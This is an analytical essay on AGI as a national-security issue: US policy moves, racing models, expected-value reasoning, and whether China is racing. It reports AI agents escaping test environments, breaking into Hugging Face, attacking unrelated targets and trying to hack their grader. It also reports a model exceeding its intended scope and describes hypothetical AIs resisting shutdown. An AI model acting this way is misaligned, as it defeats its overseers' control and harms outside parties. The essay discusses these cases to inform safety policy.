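AGI might also cause "systemic shifts" in what makes a country powerful. Its widespread use could change the answers to three long-standing questions in military competition: whether it is easier to hide or to find, whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheap ones, and whether commanders should centralise decisions. Mitre says that, historically, adopting a military technology has mattered more than inventing it, and cites a 2010 book by Michael Horowitz, who later used the same idea to argue against fixating on AGI. The history supports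 rapid adoption, but it does not show whether AGI will be one of the technologies a government has to adopt.

The problem of "empowered nonexperts" is that AGI could help people who want to build a dangerous weapon but lack the knowledge. It could act as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor", explaining each step and adapting it to the person's situation. Mitre accepts that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but points out that AI agents could also carry out some of the steps.

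Mitre uses "artificial entities" to mean AGI that acts independently enough to count as an actor in world affairs. It might escape onto the internet, pursue aims its makers never intended and resist being turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a mild form of the underlying fault in OpenAI's test, where it often went beyond its intended scope.

The remaining problem is "instability" while states and companies race for AGI. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a huge advantage might attack first, even if it is wrong. This problem can arise even if AGI is impossible, as long as leaders think it is close. Kreps and colleagues therefore ask whether the ambiguous period before AGI might be the most dangerous one.

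The five problems are serious, but they support the premise about AGI's distinctive effects less well than they seem to, because less general systems could cause some of them too. A program that could only break into computers would be narrow AI, but it could still be a wonder weapon. A chatbot well below human level in most subjects could still teach somebody dangerous chemistry. Because of this kind of mismatch, participants in the discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists sensibly wanted policymakers to look at particular abilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, instead of definitions based on test scores. AGI would still be a special case because it could create all five problems at once, which might overwhelm officials who had planned for each separately.

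### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). This was the first of its ten key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The commission wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest procurement priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

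The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that only equalled people in every domain would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which describes superintelligence. Because the two parts set different standards, Congress could fund the programme for years and then disagree about whether it had finished.

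The commissioners offered little evidence for the recommendation. They said that China was subsidising AI, along with chips, batteries, aviation and robotics, in pursuit of global dominance. They also wrote that China and the United States were "neck and neck", but the full sentence, quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, is about emerging technologies in general and says that the leader varies from one to another. The full report, which is nearly 800 pages long, mentions AGI only a handful of times, all in connection with the recommendation, and gives no evidence that China was racing to build it.

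Two commissioners gave their own reasons. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the balance of power. Helberg may well be right, but exploiting a technology means using it, so his point supports adopting AI at least as strongly as it supports reaching AGI first.

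### Why the same premises lead to opposite policies

A person can accept all three premises and still conclude that nobody should race. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into "doctrines", two of which show how. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but they expect people to lose control of it and everyone to die, including the winner of the race. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the extinction doctrine in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and want a worldwide halt.

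The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether the builders of a superintelligence could control it. Which country is ahead matters enormously, but only if the builders would have that control. Aschenbrenner thought the control problem was solvable but a rushed effort could easily fail, so he wanted a lead partly to allow time for safety work. Bostrom feared that competition would tempt developers to neglect safety, and favoured collaboration.

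Others accept the premises but want neither a race nor a halt. Mitre's testimony recommends only planning. RAND has also published an argument that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could do better in the long run, if the early movers suffer harmful disruption and the latecomers manage the risks well. A government persuaded by this would spend more on withstanding failures and less on being first.

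*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two aims that the various camps could share: a world in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rivals to make that possible. Few people would object to either aim, but both are so broad that supporters and opponents of a Manhattan Project for AGI could each claim to be pursuing them.

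### An expected-value example

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing a security crisis that costs the United States $10 trillion, about a third of its annual economic output. The expected loss is then 0.20 × 0.10 × $10 trillion, or $200 billion.

Now suppose that the government could spend $5 billion on preparation that would reduce the damage from a crisis by a tenth. The expected saving is $20 billion, four times the cost. The programme would still cover its cost if the chance of AGI were only 5 per cent, so someone who thinks AGI is unlikely could support it.

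The sceptics' point about opportunity cost fits into the same sum. If spending the $5 billion on the adoption of existing AI would bring a certain benefit of $12 billion, then preparation is the better use of the money only when the chance of AGI is above 12 per cent. (A government that can afford $10 billion should do both.)

A crash programme to build AGI is harder to assess because it changes the chances of both AGI and a crisis. Suppose it costs $20 billion and raises the chance of AGI within ten years to 30 per cent. Being ahead might give American developers time to be careful, halving the chance of a crisis. But rushing might make them careless and provoke rivals, raising that chance by half.

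| Policy | Chance of AGI | Chance of a crisis if AGI arrives | Expected loss | Cost of policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20% | 10% | $200bn | $0 | $200bn |
| Prepare | 20% | 10% | $180bn | $5bn | $185bn |
| Race, with a lead that allows care | 30% | 5% | $150bn | $20bn | $170bn |
| Race, with haste that causes mistakes | 30% | 15% | $450bn | $20bn | $470bn |

Racing is the best policy in the table if the chance of a crisis is 5 per cent, and by far the worst if it is 15 per cent. Nobody knows how to measure that chance to within ten percentage points. The example also leaves out the benefits of AGI, which might be very large and would make a race look better. The value of preparation depends less on the chance of a crisis or the benefits of AGI, because planning for a crisis does little to bring AGI closer.

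### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

The example caps the loss at $10 trillion. Without some cap, this way of reasoning can justify almost anything. Bostrom illustrated the problem in a 2009 paper, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability Pascal assigns to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

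Something similar happens if the possible loss is human extinction and somebody values it at, say, a billion trillion dollars. The $5 billion preparation programme would then be worth its cost even if the chance of extinction were one in 20 billion. The same reasoning would justify a programme against alien invasion. It could equally rule out the AGI programme, because there is presumably also a one-in-20-billion chance that preparing for AGI would itself cause extinction, perhaps by frightening a rival into something reckless.

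The usual reply is that the probabilities people give for AI are not tiny. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at about 5 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent, or about one in 260. Governments act on much smaller risks. NASA tracks asteroids, though the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million.

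This reply answers the objection that the argument depends on minuscule probabilities. It does not show that the estimates are accurate, and the experts in the tournament put the probability of extinction by AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Such estimates rest mostly on judgments about arguments, whereas astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting them and calculating their orbits.

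How much this matters depends on how expensive the policy is. Spending a few billion dollars on inspectors, better security and crisis planning can be worthwhile even on the lowest of these estimates, without assigning a value to extinction. A wartime mobilisation to build AGI, or a worldwide ban on it, would impose far larger costs if the estimates were wrong. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) makes the modest case by advising national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans whether they are bullish or bearish about AI. Its title goes further than this advice, because leaders can prepare for the worst without assuming it will happen.

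### How the US government has begun to plan

Republican senator Mike Rounds chaired the subcommittee that heard from Mitre in March 2025. Four months later, he introduced U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. The bill defined AGI as AI that could equal or surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and called it "distinct from narrow artificial intelligence systems", a distinction that the main legal definitions of AI leave out.

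The idea became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The final text, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), mentions AGI repeatedly but no longer defines it. It defines "innovation ecosystem" and borrows the five-part definition of "artificial intelligence" from the 2019 defence act.

Section 1535 required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are its chairs, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. They must meet at least every three months. Their duties include:

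- forecasting which technologies could lead to AGI, from frontier models to computer chips modelled on the brain
- assessing whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against their use of it
- working out how general-purpose AI would affect commanders, including whether people could override it
- writing a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones.

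What counts as "more advanced than any existing" changes as new models are released. Several models released in 2026 were more advanced than any that existed when the act passed, and are now ordinary products. If the members read the phrase as referring to the present day, this part of their work will always concern the next generation of models, whether or not anybody calls it AGI. That may be more useful than a definition would have been.

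Congress dropped another part of the Rounds bill, under which the committee would have considered new ways of paying for AGI, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees. The enacted version deals more with planning than with buying. It is also a small part of the act. In a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of which aim to speed up adoption. Congress evidently did not think it had to choose between adopting current AI and planning for AGI.

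Little is publicly known about what the committee has done. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal authority ends 11 months later, on 31 December 2027. This timetable is strange for anyone who believes that institutions need years to prepare, because the committee could cease to exist soon after identifying the preparations needed.

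The White House has relied more on agreements with companies. When the White House announced an accord with the industry in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A new Super Intelligence Force is to put the accord into practice with six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Despite the force's name, these arrangements apply to companies that build frontier models and do not depend on anyone deciding whether AGI has arrived.

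RAND has meanwhile been rehearsing for AGI outside government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as the senior committee of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a crisis. Such exercises cannot show how likely a crisis is, but they are a useful and inexpensive way to find out beforehand if none of the participants knows who has the authority to act.

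In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed requiring the Pentagon to run such exercises. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to run war games, write response plans and look for gaps in the department's legal powers. Officials would also consider protecting the most dangerous systems with rules like those for nuclear secrets, and assess whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a single secure project. The Pentagon would therefore study the Commission's recommendation rather than adopt it, which suits the evidence better.

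Harrigan's amendment defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyberattack, persuasion, weapons science and self-improvement. This standard is higher than the Rounds bill's and more closely tied to military danger. The amendment would still require the Pentagon to write its own definitions, dividing AGI into tiers according to the abilities that matter most for national security.

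## How each view changes the picture of rivalry

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that competition over AI is a race only if it has an end state. People don't talk about a race to have a large economy, for example, because no country could ever reach the end of it. For AI, the only clear end state they see is a decisive advantage. People who put AGI at the centre of policy often think the rivalry between the United States and China has such an end. Those who leave AGI out usually see the rivalry as closer to economic growth, in which a country can be ahead in one decade and behind in the next.

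### A contest with a finish line

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, stated the finish-line view in September 2026. He said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). If second place is worth nothing, a country should accept large risks to avoid it.

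Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models what happens to safety when every competitor reasons like this. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, because the team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

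A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping seldom changes the winner.

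Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. It also loses ε/*n* from the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams have no reason to change *s* when the gain equals the loss, which happens when *s* = µ/*en*. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/*en*, or zero if µ is at least *en*.

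With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the teams could trust each other to be completely safe, each would have a 50 per cent chance of building a working AI, instead of 25 per cent. But if only one team were careful, its rival would usually win. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everybody's. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

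| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes everyone safer. Information about the teams' capabilities increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to take risks. This is a concern for real AI competition, because companies publish their test scores on the day they launch a model.

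More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

The model assumes that the first AI ends the contest, that nobody can steal it, and that safety always slows development. Even the last assumption is open to doubt. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks or months, so a steadier developer might have lost no time.

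### A contest without a finish line

Before he wrote about AI, Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. He called this adoption-capacity theory. If an innovation is cheap and requires little reorganisation, it spreads quickly and the pioneer loses its advantage. If it is expensive and disruptive, few states manage to adopt it, and those that do can stay ahead for decades.

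The aircraft carrier was both expensive and disruptive. Britain completed the first one with a full-length flat deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. But the air force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and many British admirals saw planes mainly as scouts and support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies overtook Britain in working out how to use carriers as a striking force, and by 1942 they were fighting battles in which the opposing ships were never in sight of each other. Hardly any other navy followed. China commissioned its first carrier only in 2012.

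The theory predicts that an army can acquire a good AI model fairly easily, because companies have already paid for most of the development and software is cheap to copy, but that reorganising the army around the model will be much harder. In his 2018 article on narrow AI, Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly if it stayed close to commercial products, which would leave little first-mover advantage.

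Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, make a country powerful only when industries of all kinds adopt them. This adoption takes decades and many ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, which used computers more widely.

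Ding thinks this argument favours the United States, although people often assume it favours China because Chinese factories use so many robots. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he says that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. He also finds that China lags well behind in getting its civilian and military sectors to share technology, facilities and staff. The diffusion view therefore does not settle who is ahead, because the answer depends on whether an analyst counts robots or cloud contracts.

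Ding's history is a good reason to expect delays, but AI might still spread faster than electricity did. He discusses an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any of the code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to switch to designing work environments for agents and checking the results. Ding infers that an economy or an army will need a long time to make the same adjustment. That seems right for a government ministry, but the three engineers did adjust, and new firms that work this way from the start could take business from older ones that never adapt.

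### Whether a lead compounds

The first country to reach AGI would win in Bessent's sense only if four conditions hold, any of which could fail: its lead compounds, rivals cannot copy its system, the lead turns into power, and the country keeps control of the system.

A lead compounds if being ahead helps a country get further ahead, which takes more than rapid progress. Suppose AI doubles in ability every six months in both countries. A country with a six-month lead is then always twice as far along, and its rival always reaches the same point six months later. The gap widens only if better AI shortens the time to the next doubling. If the leader's doublings take six months, then three, then one and a half, its AI improves eightfold in ten and a half months. A follower that left the same starting point six months later has not yet finished its first doubling, so the leader is nearly five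 times ahead instead of twice. (The same arithmetic gives infinite ability in month 12, so something would have to slow it down.)

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says this feedback has begun. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it helps build the next generation of AI. More computing power could strengthen the effect by letting a laboratory run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

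But if AI speeds up research by writing code and running tests while people still supply the ideas, research can accelerate only so far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a follower has an easier job than a leader, because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns at the frontier and the follower can learn from the leader's models. On present evidence, a lead in AI makes research faster, but nobody has shown that this makes the lead grow without limit.

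### Whether rivals can copy the system

The premise about copying is the weakest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would protect an AI company against the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state. Observers generally put the leading companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to level four. A spy who copies the file containing a model's numerical parameters gets the result of years of work. A rival can also question a model through its ordinary paid service and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Parrack concludes that the American lead is "functionally illusory" as long as China could absorb most of it overnight.

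Stealing a model, however, does not give a country the computing power to run it at scale. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. A rival that stole an American model would have AI of the same quality, but the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If AI agents do most of the research and much of the fighting, that could matter more than a few months' difference in quality. A country that wants a lasting lead should therefore care more about chips and electricity than about having the newest model, which makes the contest look less like a short race.

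### Whether the lead turns into power

A better AI model does not by itself give a country a stronger army. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through a long series of levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The claim that the first to reach AGI wins depends on one particular step being enough for dominance, which would be surprising if progress is gradual.

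Writers disagree about how quickly AI capabilities can be turned into military power. In its May 2026 paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, Anthropic argues that a government could put a new military AI capability "onto the field in weeks, not years". Ding replies that armies took decades to absorb electricity, which mainly affected communications, transport and logistics rather than weapons. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that AI-driven drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and military units that know how to use them.

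I would expect both sides to be right about different weapons.

A sudden advance in AI could become a usable cyberweapon almost immediately, because cyberattacks are software. Drone fleets also depend on factories, so a country with better industry may gain more from a slightly worse model than its rival does from a better one.

Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage particularly hard to gain, because a country does not have one over a rival that can still destroy its cities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a missile defence that stops every missile. It also reports the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Nobody can test either claim, but a government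 that wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail may still be quick to fire in a crisis.

In the United States, turning a lead in AI into military power also faces a political obstacle, because companies such as Google and Anthropic own the best models. The Pentagon benefits from those models only if it can use them. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

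### Whether the winner keeps control

A country gains nothing by building AGI if it then loses control of it. Loss of control is already more than a theoretical worry. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the software that graded its work. According to Parrack, OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. The damage was small, but it happened even though OpenAI was supposed to be watching these agents.

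Control also has to stay with the right people. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States, a risk that is often missing from arguments about beating China.

If each of the four premises had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four held would be only 24 per cent. A chance that size deserves attention, but it doesn't come close to justifying Bessent's certainty. The premises are also in tension. The faster a lead compounds, the more likely it is to become overwhelming before rivals can respond, but the less time its owners have to check what they are building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about an intelligence explosion, the extreme case of recursive self-improvement. A government that gained a decisive advantage this quickly would therefore find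 it hard to hold.

### Amodei's case for keeping a lead

Amodei accepts much of this but still wants the United States to stay ahead. He proposes slowing the improvement of frontier models so safety work can catch up. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

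In Bauschard's summary of the essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expects those projects to run risks of losing control that American companies are "carefully preventing", and thinks that if they avoided disaster they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

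Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks what the lead is supposed to be in. He says a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, as when one country can launch cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or repair. By that standard, Amodei's drones are a strange example because they depend heavily on manufacturing.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of forgetting, when he turns to China, that AI might escape human control. That is a little unfair, because Amodei explicitly mentions the risk for Chinese projects. His confidence in the American projects is odd, since the incident that convinced him to slow down happened at an American company, and he says in the same essay that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

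Aschenbrenner had similarly argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. Amodei's plan for evaluators and agreed limits partly addresses the second assumption but not the first. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A lead meant to give Washington time for safety work could therefore prompt Beijing to act.

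Parrack thinks the United States can safely slow down by more than a few months, because its main advantage is in computing power. Suppose the United States has nine units of it and China has one. If China used half a unit for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for putting AI to work, 17 times China's 0.5. The conclusion depends on the advantage lasting, but the example shows that Amodei's limit leaves much more room to slow down if the lead is measured in chips rather than in months of research.

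### The case against racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a purely selfish country. They grant, at first, the assumptions that usually support a race: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it brings a decisive advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. They then represent the choice with payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter. These are the payoffs to one country, with the racers' view first and their own revision after the arrow:

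| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

The original numbers form a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the rival does, racing pays better, although both countries would prefer that neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race because it makes catastrophes more likely. These include a takeover by AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that together bring down society, and a gradual surrender of decisions to machines. Technical work on making AI obey its designers would directly address only the takeover. A race also undermines that work, because if AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because a decisive advantage is less certain than racers assume.

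They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is better whatever the rival does. With their revised numbers, this is true only in a narrow sense, because racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back. Racing is still better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival would hold back would race.

To complete their argument, they deny that the rival's choice is fixed, since a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too. Say the payoffs are real quantities, and the rival holds back with a probability of 80 per cent if we hold back and 30 per cent if we race. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and racing is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. But if the rival holds back 80 per cent of the time whatever we do, racing is worth 2.6 and is the better choice. The philosophical case against racing thus depends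 on how much each government's behaviour affects the other's, which is a political question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and they doubt that China is racing now. Their numbers also leave out the possibility that human extinction would be far worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen their case considerably.

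### Two countries, two leads

Suppose country A leads by six months in frontier models and country B leads by three years in using AI in its factories and armed forces.

| | If the contest is to reach AGI | If the contest is to adopt AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead | A, by six months | B, by three years |
| What A should fear | Theft of its models, or an accident caused by haste | Owning the best models and hardly using them |
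| What A should do first | Secure its laboratories and its supply of chips | Train engineers and reform military purchasing |
| Whether A should release its best models | Only with great caution | Quickly and widely |

If each year of lead, of either kind, is worth 1 per cent of a country's annual output, B gains 3 per cent from its three-year lead in adoption and A gains half a per cent from its six-month lead in models. By closing half of its gap in adoption, A would recover 1.5 per cent, three times what its whole lead in models is worth. If instead any country with sole possession of AGI for three months gains a decisive advantage, A's six-month lead is enough, and B's factories do not help B. But a theft that cut A's lead to two months would prevent A from gaining that advantage.

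A's best policy therefore depends heavily on when AGI might come. If it is a year away, A has no time to rebuild its factories and can affect the outcome only at the frontier. If it is fifteen years away, A's present lead in models will probably no longer matter by then, while B will have had fifteen years of higher output. A does not know which is true, but protecting its models is sensible in both cases, since even a country that cares only about adoption does not want to give its companies' work away. Training engineers is also sensible in both cases, since some of them will end up in the laboratories.

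Selling chips to B is a harder decision. Someone who expects AGI next year will want to refuse. Ding argues that export controls encourage China to build its own chip industry and supply chains, a drawback that matters more if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power. A cannot both sell the chips and withhold them, so here it has to act on a guess about how soon AI will affect national power.

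### Five races

Real countries can lead in more than two ways. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China:

- to innovate at the frontier, which includes the race for AGI
- to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies
- to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption
- to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres, models and technical standards
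- to the bottom, as each side cuts corners on safety.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND think the United States leads narrowly at the frontier but is in a more precarious position elsewhere. American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy slowly. China leads in industrial robots and offers poorer countries subsidised, "good enough" systems, while American companies concentrate on wealthy customers. Kahl and Mitre recommend tax credits for industrial AI, retraining for displaced workers, public financing for digital infrastructure abroad, and crisis exercises.

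They also say that China's policy of fusing its civilian and military sectors gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into weapons. Ding's research is evidence against this. A state can order companies to cooperate with the army, but the cooperation may still be poor, so evidence about actual sharing should count for more than the existence of the policy.

Neither country should want to win the race to the bottom, but it is hard to separate from the race to innovate. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the two are the same contest, because teams cut safety in order to finish first. A government that pushes its companies to win at the frontier may enter the race to the bottom without intending to.

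CNAS's 2026 report *Superpowers and AGI* offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges in phases. This is a useful middle position, because a country could benefit most from its laboratories in one phase and from its factories in another. In one scenario in CFR's report, middle AI powers can never catch up, which suggests that an advantage might be decisive against some countries but not others. For example, the United States could be permanently ahead of Brazil and still have to bargain with China.

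Treating AI competition as several races makes it harder to mistake a good chatbot for national strength, but the races sometimes call for opposite policies. Releasing a powerful model cheaply around the world would help American companies win foreign customers, but it would also give Chinese laboratories more to distil. Kahl and Mitre want the United States to compete for those customers and to protect its lead at the frontier, but they do not rank these goals in their list.

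## Whether China is racing to build AGI

People who argue for racing to AGI usually assume that China is trying to build it first. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that people often tell him America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. He says these people often begin by admitting that they are not experts on China.

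The robots that China installs every year show that it is competing hard to adopt AI, but they are almost no evidence that it is racing to build AGI. Better evidence of an AGI race would be an official deadline for human-level AI, or a decision to give most of the country's best chips to one or two laboratories. A new Chinese chatbot is weak evidence of which goal China is pursuing, because a country would want one for both.

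### One term, two translations

The Chinese term at the centre of the dispute is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the whole term can mean either AGI or the much more modest general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a translator's note that both translations are possible, and chooses "general purpose AI" for the text it translated.

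In April 2023 the Politburo, the senior officials who lead the Communist Party, published a meeting summary that attached importance to developing "general artificial intelligence", building an innovation ecosystem for it and preventing risks, as Heide translates it in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. No earlier Politburo summary had promoted such systems. Jiang and Feng's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported the statement as a call to "pay attention to the development of AGI".

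OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier. On one reading, the Politburo was reacting to chatbots. On the other, it was thinking about AGI. Later documents that use the term have the same ambiguity:

| Document | If the term means general-purpose AI | If the term means AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo statement, April 2023 | Support the technology behind ChatGPT and control its risks | Prepare for human-level machines |
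| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | Get chips and data to companies that train large models | Fund a local attempt to build human-level AI |
| Anhui province's action plan, 2023–2025 | Help local firms find uses for large models | Make progress towards human-level AI in three years |
| National five-year plan, March 2026 | Look for ways to make AI more widely useful | Study how human-level AI might be reached |

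The modest reading is much more plausible for the provincial plan. In late 2023, Anhui's government co-hosted a national competition for applications of 通用人工智能, with more than 300 project teams, so the term must have meant technology that already existed. Beijing's measures likewise included applying the technology to medicine, finance and self-driving cars, though they also encouraged research on new approaches to building more general AI.

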